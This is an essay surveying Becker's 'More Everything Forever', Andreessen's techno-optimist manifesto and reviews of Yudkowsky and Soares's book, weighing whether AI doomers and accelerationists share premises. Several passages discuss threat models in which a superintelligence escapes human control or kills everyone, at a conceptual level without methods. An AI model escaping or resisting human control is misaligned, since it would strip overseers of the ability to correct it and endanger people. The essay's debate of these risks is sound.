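"Forever" and "infinity" may be only rhetoric. Andreessen also writes that he is not a utopian and that change happens "on the margin". He would presumably be pleased if America merely doubled its energy supply, which is physically possible.

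The limits are also further away than Becker's growth rate suggests. World energy use has grown about thirtyfold since 1800, which is closer to 1.6% a year than to Becker's 3%. At 1.6%, waste heat would not match the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide for almost 300 years. Becker has refuted what Andreessen literally wrote about energy, but this is not a reason to build fewer reactors or slow AI down this century. His case for doing so depends on his moral and political objections.

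### Who gains, and who is an enemy

Worth's reviewer reads the book as arguing that prophecies like Andreessen's justify the prophets' power in the present. Becker told Hendrix that this way of thinking gives believers "moral absolution" and that they see opponents as people who lack vision and want to keep humanity in the dark ages.

The manifesto supports him on this. Andreessen says his opponents suffer from *ressentiment*, a mixture of resentment, bitterness and rage, and that techno-optimists must help them out of a "self-imposed labyrinth of pain". He does not consider that someone might work on "trust and safety" because a product had hurt people. He also says his enemies are only ideas, which is hard to reconcile with his use of the word "murder", since only people can commit murder.

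Becker goes further and says the ideology would replace democracy with rule by a single leader, eventually an AI, and until then by the heads of technology companies. That description fits Curtis Yarvin, the anti-democratic writer Becker and Hendrix had been discussing, much better than it fits the manifesto, where Andreessen calls authoritarianism an enemy and says he wants liberal democracies to be strong.

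Becker also overstated the manifesto's claims when he told Truthdig that Andreessen claims to be the keeper of the true scientific method. Andreessen says only that he believes in "the actual Scientific Method" and in challenging experts. But Becker was fair to add that science means expecting to be wrong, not issuing a statement of beliefs. About a hundred sentences in the manifesto contain the words "We believe".

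Accountability is a better ground for Becker's complaint. He told Truthdig that people should beware the rule of engineers because nobody can vote them out. Andreessen makes the same charge against academic experts, whom he calls "unelected, and unaccountable". Customers can refuse to buy what his companies sell, as Andreessen would point out, but people who never use AI still have to live with its effects on jobs and the climate.

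Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that innovators keep only about 2% of the value their technology creates. Because the other 98% goes to everyone else, Andreessen calls innovation "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio". This is a strong argument against the view that technology enriches only its owners, but a weaker one against Becker, who worries about power. If AI created $50 trillion of value, 2% of it would be $1 trillion, and a few people who held that much could have great political influence even if everyone else was better off.

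Andreessen is also too confident about wages. He argues that comparative advantage "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology". The principle, from the economist David Ricardo, is that even someone who is best at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others. People will therefore always have something to sell, but they may not earn enough from it to live on. If a machine can do a day's legal work for a dollar, a lawyer who does the same work can't charge much more.

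In Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, the economist Noah Smith endorsed the manifesto but rejected parts of it. He uses the point about philanthropy to argue that governments have to fund research, because markets will pay for too little of it if inventors keep so little of the benefit. He gives the Covid vaccines, the internet and the Human Genome Project as examples. He would therefore take "statism", "bureaucracy" and "monopolies" off the list of enemies. The transistor came from a monopoly's laboratory, and a competent bureaucracy could approve new power lines faster than the courts do.

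Smith would take "sustainability" off the list too. He imagines a small band of people who live on fruit and then learn to cook the seeds. They eat better for a while, but no new trees grow and they starve. His solution is to learn to plant orchards, so he sees sustainability as one purpose of technology. Making New Worlds' *Extrapolating to Infinity (and Beyond)* describes how Becker also defends sustainability in his book, against people such as Bezos who equate it with stagnation. But Becker has far less faith than Smith that new inventions will achieve it.

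Smith calls himself an "active" optimist, meaning he thinks technology will keep improving life only if people choose the right policies. He points out that regulation made factories, cars and meat safe. Andreessen wants 50 billion people, but Smith is content for humanity to shrink if people choose that. His version keeps the hope of growth but avoids most of Becker's moral objections, which therefore apply more to Andreessen's techno-optimism than to techno-optimism in general. Other admirers wanted no changes. *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, in Faster, Please!, had yet to find a word in the manifesto to disagree with.

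Andreessen's firm still promotes the manifesto and the ideas behind it. In August 2025 it posted an older podcast conversation, *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025), in which Andreessen discussed the "thermodynamic roots" of e/acc and compared worries about AI to earlier debates over nuclear power. On 1 January 2026 the firm reissued a 2023 conversation about the manifesto, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023).

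Andreessen described techno-optimism in the manifesto as "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy". Meyer (2023) disagreed the day after it appeared, in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, and later events have supported Meyer's view. Andreessen has since put money into the politics of AI, and after Donald Trump returned to office he acted as what The Ideas Letter's *The New Legislators of Silicon Valley* calls a "hiring coach" for the new administration. His manifesto lists as an enemy regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the officials who are supposed to regulate it. An AI investor who helps choose a government's staff is well placed to bring that about, intentionally or not.

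## Do doomers and accelerationists share the same premises?

Andreessen lists "existential risk" among the names of a campaign against technology, and many people who work on that risk regard his firm as a leading opponent. Becker thinks doomers and accelerationists agree about more than they admit. He attacks both in *More Everything Forever*, and he returned to the subject in September 2025 with a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in The Atlantic. In that book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone on Earth.

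Karpf's *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete* gives the title of Becker's review as "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying". A useful idiot helps a cause without understanding it, so the title implies that Yudkowsky and Soares mean what they say. In the review, which the religion scholar Russell Johnson quotes in Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, Becker thinks most technology experts who invoke killer machines are "grifters" but treats Yudkowsky and Soares as earnest and wrong. He thinks they still "serve the same interests" as people who expect superintelligence to solve every problem.

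Becker thinks that doomers and accelerationists both expect superintelligence soon and imagine it as almost all-powerful, that they grew out of the same movements, and that they help the same companies. Any of these three claims could be true without the others.

### How near, and how powerful?

Yudkowsky wants much of what Altman promises. Farrell notes that Yudkowsky looks forward to perfect health and immortality, and thinks people should hope for at least mansions with robot servants for everyone. The magazine Arc points out that he and Soares still believe a benevolent superintelligence might be possible one day, though not soon. In his book, Becker sums up the creed as "align the AI, avert the apocalypse, and technology will handle the rest".

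Some longtermists think humanity is in an unusually dangerous period, after which a well-behaved superintelligence could help keep the risk of extinction close to zero for good. Manuel Del Río Rodríguez, in *More Everything Forever—a new book critique of EA*, describes how Becker draws on the philosopher David Thorstad to attack this hope. If the yearly risk of extinction is r, the chance of surviving N years is (1 − r)^N, or about e^(−rN). Over a billion years, a yearly risk of one in a billion leaves a 37% chance of survival, and one in a million leaves practically none. A commenter replied that a dozen independent settlements on different planets would rarely fail together. Spreading out would help unless a hostile AI could reach every settlement.

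Becker also doubts that intelligence gives anyone so much power. He quotes Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and essayist, who imagined Einstein trying to get an unwilling cat into a carrier. Einstein would have to use force and might still fail. Tushnet (2026), in *What Happens to a Power Fantasy Deferred?*, repeats the example with approval. But people decide where cats live, what they eat and whether they breed. Cegłowski argues more convincingly that human ability is spread across a civilisation rather than contained in single minds. This is a good objection to claims about the power of one brilliant, isolated AI, but a weaker one to claims about a million copies of an AI that already run companies and write software.

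Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* lists the premises that the argument for doom requires. Superintelligence must be possible and practical to build, current methods must be able to produce it, and chatbots must be a major step towards it. Superintelligence must also be more or less all-powerful by human standards, unfriendly by default, and very difficult to align. Altman accepts most of these premises, though he is far more hopeful about alignment.

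Andreessen accepts much less of it. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he called the idea that AI will decide to kill people a category error, because AI is code that people own and control. He also compared the movement that fears AI to an apocalyptic cult, which is close to Becker's own description. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a similar complaint on behalf of Mechanize, a company that wants AI to automate work. Becker's first claim therefore fits Altman and Yudkowsky much better than it fits Andreessen and Yudkowsky.

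The four positions look like this:

| | Is superintelligence near? | Could people control it? | What should governments do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Perhaps, but the date is hard to predict | Almost certainly not with present methods | Ban frontier AI research worldwide |
| Altman | Yes | Yes, if companies solve alignment | Spread the gains while companies keep building |
| Andreessen | He expects intelligence to keep growing but gives no date | Yes, because AI is a tool | Avoid almost anything that slows it down |
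| Becker | No | There is nothing to control yet | Limit private wealth and deal with present problems |

Doomers and accelerationists disagree enormously about control. Arc reports that Yudkowsky puts the odds of doom at 99.5% and Soares above 95%. Because of those odds, they suggest that nobody should own more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Andreessen would regard that as the worst kind of central planning.

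How soon superintelligence might arrive matters less to the doomers' case than Becker suggests. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the book argues about what would happen if someone built a superintelligence, and leaves open when or whether that will happen. In an earlier round-up, *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*, Mowshowitz reports that the journalist Matthew Yglesias doubts that superintelligence is imminent but agrees that releasing one with present knowledge would be "a profoundly dangerous act".

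The premise that AI will be very powerful also has a weaker form. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI hype, thinks people might well win a fight with a rogue AI, but he still thinks governments should worry more than they do. People can want to avoid building an AI that has a fair chance of winning without believing it would be all-powerful.

A shared premise can also be true. In 1945, physicists who wanted to use the atomic bomb and physicists who urged the government not to drop it on a city correctly agreed that it would work. If superintelligence is impossible, doomers and accelerationists are both wrong, but their agreement isn't evidence that it is impossible. Becker needs his separate arguments about intelligence to show that it is, and AI's progress in 2026 has weakened them.

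### A common ancestry

Becker has better evidence that the camps share an origin. The philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru call that origin TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements share members, donors and roots in eugenics, and that their ideas drive the race to build AGI. In his review of Becker's book, Karpf calls it an elegant way to introduce readers to the bundle. He adds effective accelerationism to the list, which the acronym leaves out.

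OpenAI's origins are the best evidence for a link. Yudkowsky began his career trying to build AGI, then began warning about it. In a review of Yudkowsky's book for Transformer, Shakeel Hashim writes that the warnings proved "intoxicating", then discusses the young Greg Brockman, who went on to co-found OpenAI. Farrell says rationalists and longtermists founded the company. That is too strong a description of Altman, who ran a startup incubator, and of Musk, but both had adopted the fear of superintelligence from writers in those circles. Some of OpenAI's staff later left to found Anthropic because they wanted to take the risk more seriously.

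Altman acknowledged Yudkowsky's influence in a February 2023 tweet, writing that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, had interested many people in it, and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. Farrell's version, that Altman thinks Yudkowsky deserves a Nobel Prize, leaves out the "might" and the joke, which is that Altman was praising Yudkowsky for bringing about what Yudkowsky most wants to prevent.

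The other main piece of evidence is a one-sentence statement from May 2023, in which the Center for AI Safety said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Del Río Rodríguez calls it the narrative climax of the book's account of effective altruism's influence. The signatories included Altman, who was building AI, Yudkowsky, who feared it, and Kurzweil, who longed for it. But Andreessen did not sign, and the founders of e/acc named their movement to mock effective altruism, so the statement links the doomers to the AI companies rather than to the accelerationists.

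Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* finds a deeper resemblance. It distinguishes "terminal extinction", in which our species dies out, from "final extinction", in which it also leaves no posthuman descendants. On this reading, Yudkowsky and Soares mainly fear the second. If so, they could accept a future without biological humans, as Verdon does, provided the right beings inherited it. Most people would find that alarming, but Yudkowsky and Verdon still disagree about whether our successors would care about anything we value.

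The fear has also spread well beyond transhumanists. Former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and Jack Shanahan, the retired general who set up the Pentagon's AI centre, both recommended Yudkowsky and Soares's book, though Shanahan doubts that AI is leading to human extinction. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), a review of a book by the journalist Garrison Lovely, places Musk and the Service Employees International Union on one side of the AI debate and Nancy Pelosi and Andreessen on the other. A theory about transhumanists cannot explain the position of the union, which represents cleaners and care workers.

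The two camps' shared intellectual ancestry matters more for explaining who gets to judge the evidence. Farrell argues that a "monocultural community" has captured the debate, and that the labs have a near monopoly on data about what the best AI can do. He cites research suggesting that Google DeepMind's papers have more citations than those of the four most influential universities combined. If people trained in one set of ideas run the companies, staff the safety groups and advise the government, they may miss the same mistakes. In Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, Josh Marshall similarly finds rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists everywhere among both AI's developers and the people warning about it. The remedy is more outside testing, which many doomers also want.

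### Whose interests?

Other critics share Becker's view that warnings help the companies. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that talk of danger is a flashy way to advertise power. Johnson quotes their slogan, "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster". Bender and Hanna accept that some people who signed statements about AI risk were sincere, but they accuse others, including Altman and Musk, of seeking investment. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* uses the line "The paranoia is the marketing" to make the same charge against OpenAI.

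The belief that AI will be immensely powerful does attract investment. Salon (2024) reported that by June 2024, OpenAI had received $13 billion from Microsoft and Anthropic $4 billion from Amazon, and people worried about AI had helped found both companies. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI*, says that a major part of SpaceX's pitch to investors in its June 2026 share sale depended on AGI or superintelligence being close. But investors were buying the promise of profit, and few of them would probably have paid more after reading that the product would kill their children.

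Johnson's own example is an Amazon commercial in which the actor Chris Hemsworth imagines Amazon's assistant, Alexa+, murdering him in several ways. Amazon obviously thought the fear could sell the product. But the commercial works by making the fear look silly, while Yudkowsky is trying to get people to take it seriously.

Warnings can still speed up the thing they warn about. In 1939 Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and the United States built one. Farrell describes something similar with AI. He says that prominent people in the Biden administration expected self-improving AI soon, and that the government restricted chip exports to China mainly so that America would develop it first. He relies on off-the-record conversations, so nobody else can check how widespread the belief was. But fear could plausibly lead to a race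 in this way, even if everyone involved is sincere.

The cynical version of the argument has become harder to defend. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, quit Anthropic on 8 September 2026. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) quotes his farewell note, in which he wrote that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by 2030 and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Becker could accept this, since he already grants that Yudkowsky and Soares are sincere. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Cal Newport responded to public warnings by Anthropic employees much as Becker might have, arguing that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can build a superintelligence.

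Political spending is a better test of whether the two camps differ than sincerity is. Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes most state regulation of AI. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a bill requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. On the other side, two former congressmen set up Public First to support candidates who favour AI safeguards, aiming to raise $50 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's advocacy arm, Public First Action, in February 2026.

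Becker thinks doomsaying helps companies sell AI. Andreessen's firm, however, spends heavily to fight the laws that people who fear AI support, which suggests that they aren't serving his interests. In a 2023 essay, Andreessen compared AI's critics to the Baptists and bootleggers of Prohibition. The Baptists sincerely wanted to ban alcohol, and the bootleggers got rich from the ban. In his view, the bootleggers are AI executives who want rules that keep out competitors.

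Both effects could be real, and Anthropic is the obvious place to look for them. It sells AI, warns about AI and pays for campaigns to regulate AI. Its interests overlap with Andreessen's when it raises money but conflict with his over regulation. They also conflict with Yudkowsky's, since the ban he wants would end Anthropic's main business. The three want such different laws that "the same interests" is too simple a description.

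Becker also complains that both camps exaggerate distant dangers and overlook the harm that careless use of AI does now. Briefly's *Publishing's New Microgenre* presents this as the core of his disagreement with them. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this complaint in survey experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about extinction made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is evidence against the idea that the public can worry about only one thing at a time. However, the experiments measured opinions rather than budgets, so fear of extinction could still divert research money.

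### What reviewers made of it

Most reviewers liked the book, though many said little about whether doomers and accelerationists share premises. Publishers Weekly called it a "biting study". Tushnet, a law professor, admired its attack on longtermism and on the supposed inevitability of the singularity. Karpf, a friend of Becker's, called it a "masterclass" and later said it was probably the best book he had read that year.

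Farrell supports the argument about shared premises most fully. He thinks the same small community supplied the hopes and the fears, and he liked the book enough to republish his review in October 2026, in *What AI debates have to do with alchemy*. But he also draws on Max Weber to make a point in the believers' favor. Weber argued that Calvinists' fear of damnation drove them to work and save, which helped create modern capitalism. Farrell wonders whether equally strange hopes produced AI models that would otherwise have seemed too speculative to fund. He also notes that the book contains little about AI as a working technology, which is a serious gap because Becker predicts what the technology can't become.

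The Atlantic's reviewer welcomed Becker's book as a "much-needed reality check" but asked whether its argument sometimes goes too far. In an extract on the review site Book Marks, the reviewer objects that most technologists are not as "blithe or blinkered" as Becker seems to suggest. The objection matters for the argument about shared premises because Becker represents each camp by its most quotable members. Mowshowitz's round-ups show how much variety this leaves out. The philosopher William MacAskill, whom Becker also attacks, rejected the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares call for in their book, and so did Mowshowitz, who loved the book. Clara Collier's *More Was Possible* complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never fully explain some of their premises.

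David Wood (2025), in *The most dangerous book about AI ever written*, gives "three cheers" to Becker's criticism of Musk, Altman, Bezos and Andreessen, but accuses him of attacking weak versions of the case for AI risk. Wood says Becker assumes that building a superintelligence would require understanding the human brain and copying it in detail. Wendy Grossman, who admired the book, also reports that Becker thinks AGI is a long way off partly because we know so little about the brain. Wood answers that engineers now create AI systems by training them, without knowing how the brain works or fully understanding how the systems work. He is right about this, and it removes one of Becker's main reasons for dismissing both doomers and accelerationists.

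Wood also mocks the argument that intelligence is not a single quantity. He imagines a chimpanzee assuring the others that they will stay in charge because humans have no single measure of superiority. The joke is fair, since an AI with very uneven abilities could still escape control.

Wood is less fair when he compares Becker to people who deny climate change, saying that both treat uncertainty as a reason to do nothing. Climate scientists have measured the warming and largely agree on its cause. Surveys about AI risk provide much weaker evidence. Becker's book cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell on their unrepresentative samples and lack of an agreed definition of AGI. Uncertainty is still a reason for caution, as Wood says, but it doesn't determine how much caution is justified.

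Del Río Rodríguez, who doesn't consider himself a longtermist or a utilitarian, calls the book's view of effective altruism "deeply, incorrigibly wrong and sectarian". He thinks Becker wants the movement to abandon billionaires and speculation for left-wing politics, and he faults the chapter for saying so little about the movement's donations to fight malaria and poverty. His best point is that anyone who gives real weight to the risk of extinction has to treat it as worse than a disaster that humanity survives. Becker avoids this conclusion only by thinking the risk negligible, so he disagrees with the doomers about probability as much as about morals.

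Becker and Karpf also complained that Yudkowsky and Soares never properly define intelligence. A New York Times reviewer had said much the same, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, replied to that review that the book defines superintelligence on page 4 and intelligence on page 20. Mowshowitz rebutted many hostile reviews in his two round-ups but did not address the one in The Atlantic. Altman, Andreessen and Yudkowsky do not appear to have replied publicly to *More Everything Forever*, and Becker does not appear to have answered Wood or Del Río Rodríguez.
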